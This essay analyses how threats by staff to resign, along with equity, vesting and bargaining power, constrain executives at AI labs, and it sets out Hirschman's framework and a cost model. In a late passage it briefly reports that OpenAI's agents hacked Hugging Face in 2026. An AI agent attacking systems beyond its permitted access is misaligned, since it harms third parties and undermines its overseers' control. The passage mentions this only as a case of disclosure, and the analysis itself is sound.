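# How staff resignations and threatened departures constrain executive decisions at AI labs

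## Who decides at an AI lab, and what staff can do when they object

AI labs are the companies, or divisions of companies, that train the most capable artificial intelligence models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their executives decide what to train, when to release it, which governments to sell to and which laws to support. The researchers who build the models have almost no formal say in these decisions. But there are few such researchers, rival labs want to hire them, and a lab that lost enough of them would struggle to continue its work.

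*Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes a small group of researchers at OpenAI and other labs who openly challenge their executives and influence company policy. An unnamed investor in OpenAI told Curi that the heads of AI companies must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. This is one person's opinion, but if it is right, the prospect of losing staff limits what executives can do, even at companies whose formal rules give staff hardly any power over them.

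### Who holds formal power

In an ordinary American corporation, stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose the chief executive and oversee the leadership, and the executives hire and manage everyone else. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, a 2023 explanation of the company's own unusual arrangements, starts from this default. Employees can vote for directors only if they own voting shares, and then only as small stockholders among many.

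OpenAI and Anthropic have both restructured the top of this chain. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and has had a for-profit business underneath it since 2019. In an October 2025 restructuring, the nonprofit took the name OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, or for-profit company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as returns for investors. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation appoints all of the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. When the restructuring closed, the Foundation held 26% of the Group, Microsoft held roughly 27%, and investors together with current and former employees held the remaining 47%. OpenAI's staff therefore own part of the company but cannot choose its directors.

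The Foundation also has a Safety and Security Committee, which can halt the release of a model. Delaware's attorney general secured a commitment that it could do so even when a release meets OpenAI's own risk thresholds, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure*. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified in *Musk v. Altman* that it had twice formally requested a delay and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, cites that testimony but doubts that the committee is well placed to oversee the company, because its members are part-time directors and there is no public evidence that it has its own staff.

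Most of the Foundation's directors, including OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also sit on the Group board they appoint. Transformer described the Foundation's directors as largely deferring to him. The Foundation has since appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's trust, to its board and safety committee, but at the Group he is only a non-voting observer. None of these arrangements gives employees a representative, and apart from Altman, the directors OpenAI lists are independent of the company.

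Anthropic divides power differently, among its founders, a trust and the holders of its ordinary shares. Libnanews' *Anthropic* dates the company's stock market listing to 19 November 2026. The public can buy Class A shares, which carry one vote each. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that a single Class F share carries 50.1% of the vote on general matters, which limits Class A shares to 49.9% however many exist. A company called Founder LLC owns the Class F share. Anthropic's seven co-founders own Founder LLC and have one vote each in it, so Dario Amodei, the chief executive, needs the support of three other co-founders to direct the share. If the founders reach no majority, the share's votes generally follow the split among Class A holders.

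The Long-Term Benefit Trust, not the founders, chooses most of Anthropic's board. The Trust has five seats, one of them empty in October 2026, and its trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic. Under the original plan, the Trust would elect one of five directors at first and eventually three (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, 2023). When the Trust appointed Vas Narasimhan, the head of the drug company Novartis, Anthropic announced that the Trust's appointees now made up a majority of the board.

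Even so, the Trust has little direct control over particular decisions. NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out that the Trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself; it can only replace directors, who could then do so. When Anthropic introduced the Trust, it said it did not expect the trustees to intervene in day-to-day decisions or ordinary commercial strategy.

Anthropic's staff have one formal right that employees elsewhere seem to lack. A further class of shares, Class E, gives employees other than the founders a vote on what International Business Times Australia's *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* calls "a narrow set of issues". The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, writing as thezvi in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, adds that these votes are almost entirely in proportion to the shares that employees have pledged to charity, and that founders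 and employees acting together can overrule the Trust. If he has read the filing correctly, staff jointly hold a reserve power over the company's governance, but an employee who has pledged nothing has almost no say in its use. The right also depends on the founders, because if fewer than three of them remain in Founder LLC for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the Class E shares disappear along with the founders' own. In any case, a stockholder vote is unsuited to most of what staff object to, since executives, under the board, decide whether to release a model or sign a contract.

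Anthropic's argument for the Trust helps explain why staff have such a small role in it. The company wanted to protect people affected by AI who have no dealings with an AI company. It thought workers, like customers and suppliers, could negotiate terms for themselves.

At other labs, one person may hold more power than anyone does at OpenAI or Anthropic. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power For Founders Ahead of IPO* reports that Mark Zuckerberg has about 60% of the votes at Meta and that Elon Musk has significant voting power at SpaceX, which now develops the Grok models. Google DeepMind is a division of Google, and its head reports to Google's chief executive. Researchers who want to change a decision at any of these companies have to persuade someone who does not need their votes.

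### Exit, voice and loyalty

The usual terms for the choices facing staff who object come from the economist Albert Hirschman. His *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) examines how people respond when a firm, party or state that they belong to or depend on gets worse. They can leave, which he called exit, or stay and try to change it, which he called voice. Hirschman also wanted to know how exit and voice affect each other. At an AI lab, exit means leaving because one objects to what the lab does, and voice covers argument, letters, refusal and organising from inside. Loyalty, his third term, is the attachment that leads people to stay and speak up when they could leave.

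Hirschman held that the possibility of exit (leaving) can strengthen voice (complaining). A manager can ignore a complaint from someone who has nowhere else to go, but has a reason to listen if that person might leave. The threat is most effective when it comes from someone who would rather stay, because a change of policy will keep them. Loyalty makes people try voice first, but the more obvious their loyalty is, the less reason a manager has to believe they will leave.

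He also saw that easy exit can weaken voice. His example was the Nigerian railway, which performed badly even though shippers could send their goods by lorry instead. Hirschman argued that this competition made improvement less likely, because the customers who would have complained most forcefully had switched to lorries, and the railway's managers, who could count on public money, hardly felt the lost revenue. Either problem could arise at a lab. The people who care most about an issue may be the first to go, leaving colleagues who are less inclined to raise it. And a departure puts little pressure on an organisation that can absorb the loss.

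Anthropic's co-founders quit OpenAI in 2020, as The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* recalls, and they now control a competitor. After leaving, they could no longer take part in OpenAI's internal arguments, and nobody can establish what OpenAI would have done had they stayed.

Staff who stay and object also risk having little influence, because dissent becomes easy to discount when everyone expects it and it never leads to a resignation. Hirschman discussed officials who opposed the Vietnam War from within President Johnson's administration. Their colleagues came to expect their doubts, listened to them, and continued as before.

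Hirschman's theory fits AI labs imperfectly because he wrote mainly about customers and members. A customer who changes brands usually gives up very little, while a researcher who resigns may forfeit a fortune. But the researcher's departure can also hurt the lab more, because the researcher makes the product and can go and make it for a competitor.

### Leaving, threatening, signing, refusing

News reports of a "revolt" at a lab often lump together quite different acts, and executives have different reasons to respond to each.

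Staff most often leave for a better job, which need not involve any objection to the lab's decisions. Lucas Beyer, Alexander Kolesnikov and Xiaohua Zhai, for example, left OpenAI for Meta in 2025, during Meta's recruiting drive. Such departures can hurt a lab badly, but the obvious remedy is better pay or more interesting work, which executives can offer without changing any policy.

A protest resignation is a departure whose stated reason is an objection to the company's conduct. The definition uses the stated reason because people seldom leave for a single reason, and outsiders can check only the one they give. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices. Curi reports that several colleagues who stayed then endorsed his concerns, so his resignation prompted others to speak up.

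A threatened departure comes earlier, when staff say, or executives can infer, that they will leave if a decision stands. The best-known case is the letter of November 2023 in which most of OpenAI's employees threatened to move to Microsoft after the board dismissed Altman. Such a threat is a form of voice, but its influence comes from the possibility of exit. It is the only one of these acts that lets executives bargain, because they can still keep the staff involved.

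Most staff letters don't threaten resignations. More than 1,000 people backed the "pacing the frontier" petition, which Curi counts among the letters that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed at pivotal moments. Signing doesn't commit anyone to leaving, but it may give executives some idea of who might. Many signatures from one important team would worry them more than the same number scattered across the company.

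Staff can also refuse a task while keeping their jobs. In 2018 a group of Google engineers refused to build a security feature that the company wanted in order to compete for sensitive military contracts. Such a refusal withholds labour from only one project, so its effect depends on whether someone else can and will do the work.

Whistleblowers take their objections outside the company, to a regulator or the public. In 2024, OpenAI whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's agreements with staff discouraged them from reporting concerns to the authorities. In such a case the pressure comes from the regulator's powers, so it matters little whether the whistleblower is a prominent scientist or someone easily replaced.

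In a dismissal, the company rather than the employee ends the relationship. On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. Curi took this as a signal that OpenAI would tolerate only so much dissent, while OpenAI said the three had broken the trust on which the security of its systems depends. Although a dismissal reduces headcount just as a resignation does, it is not evidence that executives fear losing people, and if anything this case suggests they were willing to lose these three.

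### Equity and vesting

What an employee gives up by leaving depends heavily on equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to acquire them. Labs pay researchers partly in equity. The company normally promises a number of shares at the start, which "vest", or become the employee's own, in instalments. If a lab promises 4,000 shares that vest evenly over four years, a researcher who leaves after two and a half years keeps 2,500 and loses the 1,500 unvested shares.

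Staff at a private company can generally sell their vested shares only when the company allows it. In 2025, Anthropic let current and former employees with at least two years' service sell back up to 20% of their shares, to a maximum of $2 million each, at a price that valued the company at $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. By October 2026 the expected valuation was $1.5 trillion, about 24 times as much, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*. Each share has gained less than that because Anthropic has issued new shares to raise money, but anyone with a large unvested holding from 2025 would now forfeit a very large sum by resigning.

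Growth on this scale can also make it easier to leave. Once people can sell vested shares worth more than they will ever spend, they can afford to forfeit the rest. Curi mentions that the most sought-after researchers have also negotiated pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars and favourable vesting schedules, which presumably let them leave sooner with more money.

Staff at a lab have few votes but many ways to object, and how much they stand to lose by objecting varies greatly from one person to the next. The remaining question is when the prospect of losing them changes what executives do. Counting resignations does not settle it, because executives may give way before anyone leaves, or change nothing after a dozen people go. The people involved also disagree about why executives act. OpenAI recently backed an independent auditing bill in California, and employees told Curi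 that they had helped to move the company away from resisting regulation. An OpenAI spokesperson attributed the change to what the company was seeing in its own technology. Other people close to the labs pointed to political backlash and safety incidents, either of which might have pushed executives the same way even if no researcher had wanted to leave.

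## What gives a threat to leave its force

In 2019 Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, told an interviewer that AI researchers should refuse to work for companies whose results they disagreed with. He said researchers were scarce, so each had a lot of power. Belfield (2020) used those remarks in *Activism by the AI Community* to introduce an early academic account of why staff at AI companies sometimes win disputes with management.

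Belfield borrowed a definition of bargaining power from research on trade unions. One side has power to the extent that it can inflict losses on the other for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing its own losses. When staff threaten to leave, executives have to compare what the company would lose from the departures with what it would lose by meeting the staff's demands. The more the first loss exceeds the second, the more leverage the staff have.

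### When executives should give way

Suppose that *n* people threaten to leave over a decision. Executives think that each of them will go with probability *q*, and that each departure will cost the company *v*. Giving way will cost *C*. If executives care only about these costs, they should give way when

q × n × v > C

The left-hand side is the expected loss from refusing: the number of people likely to go (q × n) times the loss from each.

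The probability q matters because executives have to decide before they know who would actually leave. Strictly, q should include only departures that a concession would prevent. A researcher who has already accepted a better job elsewhere will leave anyway, so executives gain nothing by conceding to them.

When a researcher leaves, the company loses their work but also stops paying them, so the loss v is different from their pay. It comes from the delay to a project, the search for a successor and whatever the researcher goes on to build for a rival. If the company could hire an equally good replacement tomorrow for the same pay, even a very well-paid researcher would have almost no leverage.

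Executives who reverse a decision to keep staff from leaving give up revenue, contracts and anything else they valued about the original decision. They lose little overall if they had only slightly preferred it to the alternative.

Suppose twelve researchers who train a lab's largest models threaten to resign. Executives think each has a 30% chance of leaving and that each departure would cost $50 million. The expected loss is 12 × 0.3 × $50 million, or $180 million. If the researchers want the lab to drop a project worth $25 million, executives should agree. If they want a delay that would cost $2 billion, executives should refuse and expect to lose three or four people.

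| People threatening to leave (n) | Chance that each goes (q) | Expected loss at $50m each | Enough for a $25m concession? | Enough for a $2bn delay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.04 | $24m | No | No |
| 12 | 0.3 | $180m | Yes | No |
| 12 | 1 | $600m | Yes | No |
| 134 | 0.3 | $2.01bn | Yes | Yes |

The twelve can win the minor concession if executives see just over a 4% chance that each will leave. They cannot win the delay even if executives are certain that all of them will go. Doubling q, the perceived chance that each person will leave, has the same effect as doubling n, the number of people threatening to leave. But q cannot exceed 1, so a small group soon needs more people to strengthen its threat.

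The force of a threat to leave also depends on who joins it. Suppose another 1,000 employees join, but each has only a 2% chance of leaving, and losing each one would cost the lab $1 million. Together they add $20 million to the expected loss, which is less than two more researchers like the original twelve would add.

A post on the blog Astral Codex Ten argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, an AI company would want to negotiate, because good researchers are worth tens of millions of dollars each and are nearly irreplaceable. With numbers like these, the argument works for demands the company can meet at little loss, but not for those that would mean a very large one. The post suggests that staff at rival labs could get around this limit by acting together. Suppose OpenAI's leaders want to build an AI system whose design makes it harder to monitor, because they fear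 Anthropic will build one first. If Anthropic's staff threaten to strike over the same design, OpenAI gives up less by abandoning it. In the model's terms, coordination lowers C. The post acknowledges that Meta or the Chinese company DeepSeek could still go ahead, and that such a deal might be on the edge of what the law allows.

### Knock-on departures, publicity and precedent

The model treats departures as independent, but one person's departure can prompt colleagues to leave too. If every two departures prompt one more on average, the total doubles (1 + ½ + ¼ and so on), and the expected loss in the example rises from $180 million to $360 million. Exame's *Entrar na Anthropic virou passaporte para o clube dos milionários* (2026), a Brazilian article based on reporting by Axios, describes how frequent exits delay research programmes and unsettle the people who remain.

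Whether people decide together also affects how likely the worst case is. If the twelve researchers decide independently, the chance that all of them leave is about one in two million. If they have agreed to go together or not at all, it is 30%. The expected loss is $180 million either way if each departure costs the same. In practice, losing a whole team would probably cost much more than twelve times as much as losing one member, because nobody who understood the work would be left. Executives therefore have more reason to fear a group with a firm agreement than the simple formula implies.

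Publicity about a departure can also harm a lab, largely regardless of how productive the person was. Astral Codex Ten predicts that firing striking researchers would make national news and badly damage a lab's image. A resignation can do similar damage, especially at a company that relies on its reputation for safety to attract staff and customers.

A threat to leave has less force when executives worry about setting a precedent. If they give way once, they may face more demands, which together can be much harder to meet than the first. Dario Amodei reasoned similarly about pay at Anthropic in 2025, when he declined to give raises to staff whom Meta had offered $100 million packages. He said that panicking and treating people unfairly would destroy the company's culture, according to Exame's *CEO da Anthropic diz que funcionários permanecem na empresa por 'missão'* (2026). He also said that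 only two employees had gone directly to Meta. This is his own account, and he has an interest in telling it to investors, but it shows how an executive might refuse a demand that would be easy to meet on its own.

### What it costs to give way

Executives give up far more by meeting some demands than others. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised, Curi reports. He kept the money and gave up only whatever political benefit he had hoped the donation would buy. Even a weak threat could outweigh that benefit. Curi does not establish, however, that anyone threatened to leave over the donation.

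A delay to a major model is far more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to pay SpaceXAI about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all of the capacity is available, which it expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Most of its large computing contracts cannot be cancelled, and its revenue for the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $5.6 billion a month, as thezvi notes. During a month's delay, Anthropic could still use the computers for other work and sell its existing models, so it would not lose all of this money. But losing even a tenth of a month's revenue would cost it $560 million, about three times the expected loss in the invented example.

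Threats to resign carry less force when staff demand that a company give up something central to its business. On thezvi's reading of the documents for Anthropic's initial public offering (IPO), its first sale of shares to the public, the company's core plan is to use AI systems to build better AI systems, and it claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Executives who believe that would expect stopping to destroy nearly all of the company's value. No plausible number of resignations would persuade them to stop unless other labs stopped too.

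### Pay and rival offers

Belfield cited 2018 press reports that AI specialists with little or no industry experience could earn $300,000 to $500,000 a year in salary and stock. At OpenAI, stock awards alone now average $1.5 million per employee across about 4,000 people, according to Fore's *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average* (2026). That comes to $6 billion, the amount Fortune (2025) reported OpenAI would spend on stock pay in 2025. The most sought-after people earn far more. Meta began offering deals worth $100 million or more in 2025, according to Newcomer's *Hot AI Summer*. In its IPO filing, Anthropic called the competition to hire and keep qualified staff "exceptionally intense" (quoted in Fore's *Anthropic's potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*).

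These offers make it easier to believe that a researcher will leave, so they raise q. They are weaker evidence about v, because high pay shows what a researcher's work is worth, not how much the company would lose overall once it no longer had to pay for that work. Retention bonuses are better evidence, because a company gains from one only if keeping the person is worth more than the bonus. HR Grapevine (2025) reported that OpenAI gave one-time bonuses, some worth millions of dollars, to some of its top researchers and engineers in August 2025, after Meta's recruiting push. To take invented figures again, if a $2 million bonus cuts the chance of a departure from 30% to 10%, the company must put the loss at $10 million or more.

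Bonuses also give executives an alternative to changing a policy. If keeping the staff costs less than changing the policy, executives have no financial reason to concede. Bonuses should work well on staff tempted by a rival's offer of more money, and less well on those who object to what the lab is doing.

Researchers also move for reasons other than money. Exame lists access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds and freedom to pursue their own technical approach. In mid-2026 Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. Lilian Weng left Thinking Machines, the start-up she co-founded, and reportedly returned to OpenAI. Meta had also lost several of its expensive recruits soon after hiring them.

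Only a handful of companies have enough computing power to train the largest models, so anyone who objects to the industry as a whole has few other places to go. A researcher who dislikes one lab's military contract may find a rival that has refused similar work, but one who thinks every lab is moving too fast may have to give up the work altogether. Executives know this, so they may doubt a threat to leave over the pace of development more than a threat over a single contract.

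An unusually good job offer can remove most of the risk of leaving, as Microsoft's did for OpenAI's staff in 2023. A non-compete clause, which bars someone from joining a rival for a time, raises that risk where courts will enforce it.

### Shares that hold people and shares that free them

Start-ups have traditionally made new employees wait a year before any of their shares vest, and then the first quarter of the grant vests at once. *OpenAI Eliminates the 1-Year Vesting Cliff for Employees* (Walker, 2025) describes this rule, called a one-year cliff, as a way of retaining staff. OpenAI cut the wait to six months in April 2025 and told staff in December that it was abolishing the wait entirely, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). Elon Musk's xAI also shortened its wait in the summer of 2025.

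With the same grant of 4,000 shares over four years, a recruit who left after six months would keep nothing under the old rule, but 500 shares with monthly vesting and no cliff. OpenAI gave up some of its hold on new employees to attract them, which also made it less risky to leave a rival for OpenAI. The change therefore strengthens threats to leave at several labs, although most of a new employee's grant still takes years to vest.

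Share sales can free longer-serving staff to leave a lab. OpenAI let staff sell $6.6 billion of shares at a price that valued the company at $500 billion, according to The Edge Singapore. More than 600 people sold shares in that October 2025 round, and about 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, according to a less authoritative source, Value The Markets' *OpenAI and Anthropic Enable $14 Billion Employee Liquidity Through Tender Offers*. Anyone who received $30 million, even before tax, can probably afford to resign on principle.

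When Anthropic let staff sell shares in early 2026, at a valuation of $350 billion, they sold less than investors wanted to buy, according to SightsIn Plus' *Why Anthropic Employees Are Refusing to Sell Their Shares* (2026). Staff expected the shares to rise, and by November the company was worth more than $1 trillion. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* reports that Andrew Benson, who runs the private-company share marketplace Hill, told CNN that Anthropic had lost very few people because employees knew what leaving would cost them.

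This reason to stay remained after the IPO. At the end of September, people with options to buy Anthropic's shares had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic IPO set to make thousands of employees millionaires* (2026). The holders could not yet take the other $46 billion or so with them if they left.

The gains are also very uneven. Anthropic grew from about 940 employees at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 by September 2026, so at least four in five had joined since 2024. Weinberg found in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires* that most of the wealth would go to the smaller, earlier group. Options granted in 2024 on $1 million of stock covered stock worth about $66 million, on average, once they vested. Hill estimated that around 600 employees held more than $100 million each. Reuters could not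 verify estimates of this kind, but early employees can more easily afford to leave than recent ones, who have smaller fortunes and more shares still to vest.

Anthropic also limits how quickly staff can sell their shares. They could sell 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its 2026 results. After that, most must schedule their sales in advance, and many must wait 60 days between making a plan and selling, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. These rules delay when people feel rich but don't directly punish them for leaving. In *Will Anthropic's IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*, published on the day of the listing, Palazzolo treated the effect on staff as an open question. It will probably stay open well into 2027 because most shares are still unsold.

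A fall in the share price can both weaken and strengthen a threat to leave. Nolan (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* that Anthropic's market value was about $1.76 trillion at the end of its first day of trading and then slipped towards $1 trillion. A fall like this makes staff poorer, but it also reduces the value of the unvested shares they would give up by leaving.

OpenAI's staff cannot sell their shares on a public market and still depend on sales that the company arranges. OpenAI filed confidentially for an IPO in June 2026, but Altman later signalled that it would not go ahead, according to the L.A. Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026).

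Even researchers who plan to give their money away have a reason to delay resigning. Anthropic employees hired before 17 May 2024 can pledge up to half of their vested shares to charity, and the company adds three shares for every one pledged, according to Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall*. If the scheme also covers shares that vest later, someone who resigns just before $1 million of shares vest could cost charities up to $2 million.

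Amodei has reportedly worried that high pay attracts people who care more about money than about Anthropic's mission. Fore writes that the company has asked job candidates how they would feel if it abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. People who could accept that outcome would find it easier to forfeit their shares by resigning. If the question identifies such people, Anthropic is selecting staff whose threats to resign it would have to take seriously.

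### Who has leverage, and who has less

Few employees at AI labs have much leverage on their own. Anthropic's revenue over the year to September 2026 came to about $6.6 million per employee, by thezvi's account, but the company would not lose that sum each time somebody left. Many of its employees are not researchers. Of more than 600 jobs it was advertising around the start of November, about 120 were in sales and just over 60 in AI research and engineering. Exame describes labs repeatedly paying for the same few people. Those people could do a lab serious harm by leaving, while most of their colleagues could do so only as part of a large group.

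Safety researchers may have less leverage than the people who build models. Losing the person who knows how to run a lab's largest training runs may delay its next product, whereas without someone who tests models for dangerous behaviour, the product may come out on time or even sooner. Executives who care mainly about speed could then see little harm in the tester's departure.

There is little evidence that a safety researcher's threat to leave carries less force than an engineer's. Anthropic said that about 6% of the computing power for its AI research went to safety work during a sample week in July 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. That may reflect the company's priorities, but safety research may also need less computing power. Labs do compete for some safety staff. According to a headline in The Edge Singapore, OpenAI filled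 a safety job listed at $555,000 with someone from Anthropic. A safety researcher who resigns in protest may also attract more publicity than an engineer, because the public is likely to treat the resignation as a warning from an expert.

Safety staff have the most leverage when the people who build the models agree with them, as some do. Weinberg reports that Nicholas Joseph, an early Anthropic employee responsible for training its models, signed the July 2026 petition on pacing AI development and wrote that a rapid acceleration in capabilities might be dangerous for society. Executives would have more to fear if someone in his position threatened to leave than if most of the other signatories did.

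### What has changed since Belfield's paper

Belfield explained the bargaining power of AI staff with five factors from labour research: the company's products, the rules and institutions of bargaining, how much the work depends on skilled people, the supply of replacements, and the staff's commitment to acting together. He thought all of them favoured staff except the rules and institutions, since few tech workers belonged to unions and many had signed agreements that prevented them from speaking publicly.

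He was least sure about the supply of replacements. Estimates of the number of AI specialists ranged from about 22,000 to 300,000, and he expected universities and online courses to produce many more, which would weaken the staff's position unless demand grew as fast. The pay offers of 2025 and 2026 suggest that demand for the best researchers grew faster, but this may not be true for everyone who works in AI. Some researchers told Axios they feared that automation would soon reduce their bargaining power.

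Belfield also thought large tech companies were vulnerable because they sold to consumers, who might react to bad publicity. This applies less to Anthropic, which earned nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue from two customers, according to the L.A. Times. But those customers had no long-term contracts, so they could leave quickly if the loss of key researchers made the product worse.

Belfield cited a small British survey as evidence that AI staff would really quit. In it, 16% of people working in AI said they had left a company over products they thought might harm society, compared with 5% of all tech workers. The figure covers whole careers, so executives cannot use it to estimate how many people would leave over a particular decision. The survey also dates from a time when few AI workers would have given up millions of dollars by leaving.

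He doubted that the AI community would stay united as it grew, since newcomers would not all have attended the same small conferences. Anthropic's experience partly supports this. Three former employees and two other people familiar with the company told Nolan that it had at times struggled to preserve its safety-conscious culture as it expanded. Yet despite the growth, staff at several labs supported a common position in the pacing petition.

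Belfield attributed AI researchers' influence both to their bargaining power and to their being an "epistemic community", a network of experts who share beliefs about their subject and whom decision-makers consider credible. Such experts can change a decision by persuading executives that it is a mistake, even if none of them would leave.

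## How to tell whether staff pressure changed a decision

Outsiders may see a plan, staff complaints and then a different plan, but they seldom see executives bargain with staff or listen to their arguments. The employees may say they forced the change while the executives say circumstances had changed, and each side may believe its own account. Deciding between the accounts requires asking what the executives would have done if the staff had kept quiet.

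Staff pressure influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the pressure, so every claim of influence is partly an inference. Influence can be partial. If executives delayed a contract, cut a donation or reworded a statement because of the pressure, staff influenced that change but not the rest of the decision.

Often the best available answer is a probability. Suppose there is a 20% chance that executives will drop a plan if nobody complains, and that complaints raise the chance to 70%. Across 100 such cases with complaints, executives drop the plan in 70, but in 20 of those they would have dropped it anyway. Someone who learns only that a plan died should therefore put the chance that the complaints killed it at 50 in 70, or about 71%. (This assumes that complaints never make executives more determined to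 go ahead.)

The definition gives an odd result when a plan faces more opposition than is needed to stop it. If staff anger and a consumer boycott would each have been enough, removing either one leaves the decision unchanged, so neither seems to have influenced it. It is more accurate to say that the two together changed the decision, and that executives would have given way to either alone. At OpenAI in 2026, staff, campaigners and politicians often objected to the same thing in the same month.

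### Five things to check

Political scientists who study single decisions use a method called process tracing. They work out what evidence they would expect to find if each explanation were true, then look for it. For staff pressure, there are five things to look for.

Staff pressure can only have changed a decision if the lab had previously planned to do something else. A signed contract, a public pledge or a stated position from before the complaints is enough to show such a plan. Without that evidence, staff may take credit for stopping something that nobody was going to do.

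The executives must also have known about the objection before they changed the decision. They can respond to a revolt that has not happened yet, but only if they have some reason to expect one. These conditions are easy to meet, because at a company with thousands of opinionated employees, somebody will have objected to almost any plan that executives later drop. A claim of influence is very doubtful if it fails any of these conditions, but meeting them all doesn't prove it.

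Better evidence comes from documents and participants' accounts that give the pressure as a reason. How far to trust an account depends on the speaker and the audience. People who organised a protest want to believe it worked, and campaign groups raise money on their victories. Executives who worry about setting a precedent have a motive to credit other causes. Testimony is therefore most credible when it goes against the witness's interest, as when an organiser admits that a protest made no difference.

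Finally, staff pressure has to explain the decision better than rival explanations do. The same checks apply to each rival explanation, including whether the other pressure existed at the time, whether executives knew of it, and whether it came before the change. A comparison with a company that faced similar outside pressure without a staff revolt also helps. If that company made the same change, the revolt may not have been necessary.

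### Failed protests and abandoned plans

Two opposing biases distort the public record. Reporters are more likely to hear about a protest that ended in a reversal than one that management ignored, so published cases make staff look more successful than they are. But executives sometimes drop a plan because they expect a revolt. That leaves no protest to report, and possibly no written trace of the plan, so the record also misses some of the staff's influence.

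Suppose executives at several labs consider 100 plans that their staff would hate. They quietly shelve 20 because they foresee trouble. Staff protest against the other 80, and executives reverse 10 and carry on with 70. Only 10 of the 80 protests worked, or 12.5%, but if reporters cover all 10 reversals and just 10 of the failures, a newspaper reader would conclude that protests work half the time. Counting the shelved plans, staff opposition or the expectation of it stopped 30 of the 100 plans.

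The second bias invites speculation because the theory predicts an absence of evidence. After OpenAI's agents hacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI published a good deal about what had happened. The newsletter Obsolete argued that it did so because researchers are scarce and a cover-up would have turned them against the company. This may be right, but the victim was another company, which could have exposed the attack whatever OpenAI's employees thought. No document shows that OpenAI's executives considered hiding the attack, so the claim fails to establish that there was a plan to abandon.

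Academic collections of cases have the same difficulty. A catalogue of public protests can't supply a reliable success rate, because it misses both the complaints that never became public and the plans that executives dropped before anyone protested. *The Role of Workers in AI Ethics and Governance* (Nataliya Nedzhvetskaya and JS Tan, 2021) examines about a decade of worker activism over AI. It divides the handling of a harm into identifying it, deciding what to do and responding, which helps locate the stage at which a complaint stalled. It also sorts workers' claims to a say by whether they rest on being subject to a system, having helped produce it, or knowing it at close range. Most researchers at AI labs would rely on the last two.

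### The second $25 million

The best-documented recent claim of staff influence at OpenAI concerns a political donation. In August 2025, a super PAC called Leading the Future launched with $100 million to support AI-friendly politicians of both parties (Fortune, 2025). A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future's backers included Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

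Leading the Future says it wants national rules for AI and opposes rules that "unduly constrain or delay AI development", according to Reuters' *OpenAI president seeks AI safeguards as group he funds opposes curbs* (2026). In practice, it has spent heavily against politicians who regulate AI companies. Its best-known target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's safety law for the largest AI developers. The group spent about $8.2 million opposing his run for Congress, and he narrowly lost.

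Brockman and his wife, Anna, each gave Leading the Future $12.5 million in 2025, according to federal records reported by Gizmodo (2026). The group said the couple would give $50 million in all. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the group told The New York Times in February 2026 that the other half would arrive by the end of March. So there was a plan with an amount and a date, although both came from the group that expected the money.

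Some employees were already unhappy that month. Attack of the Fanboy's *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, summarising Brockman's interview with WIRED, says that they accepted the need to deal with politicians but thought he was giving more than the business required. Brockman acknowledged the disagreement and said OpenAI had never had complete consensus, so he knew of the objection before the second payment was due. He also knew of outside pressure. The couple had given another $25 million to MAGA Inc., a super PAC that supports President Trump, and a campaign called QuitGPT was responding by urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions.

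The payment had not been made by the end of March. In May, OpenAI employees pressed Chris Lehane, the company's head of global affairs, to clarify OpenAI's relationship with the super PAC in a tense meeting, according to one employee who spoke to Transformer for *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future*.

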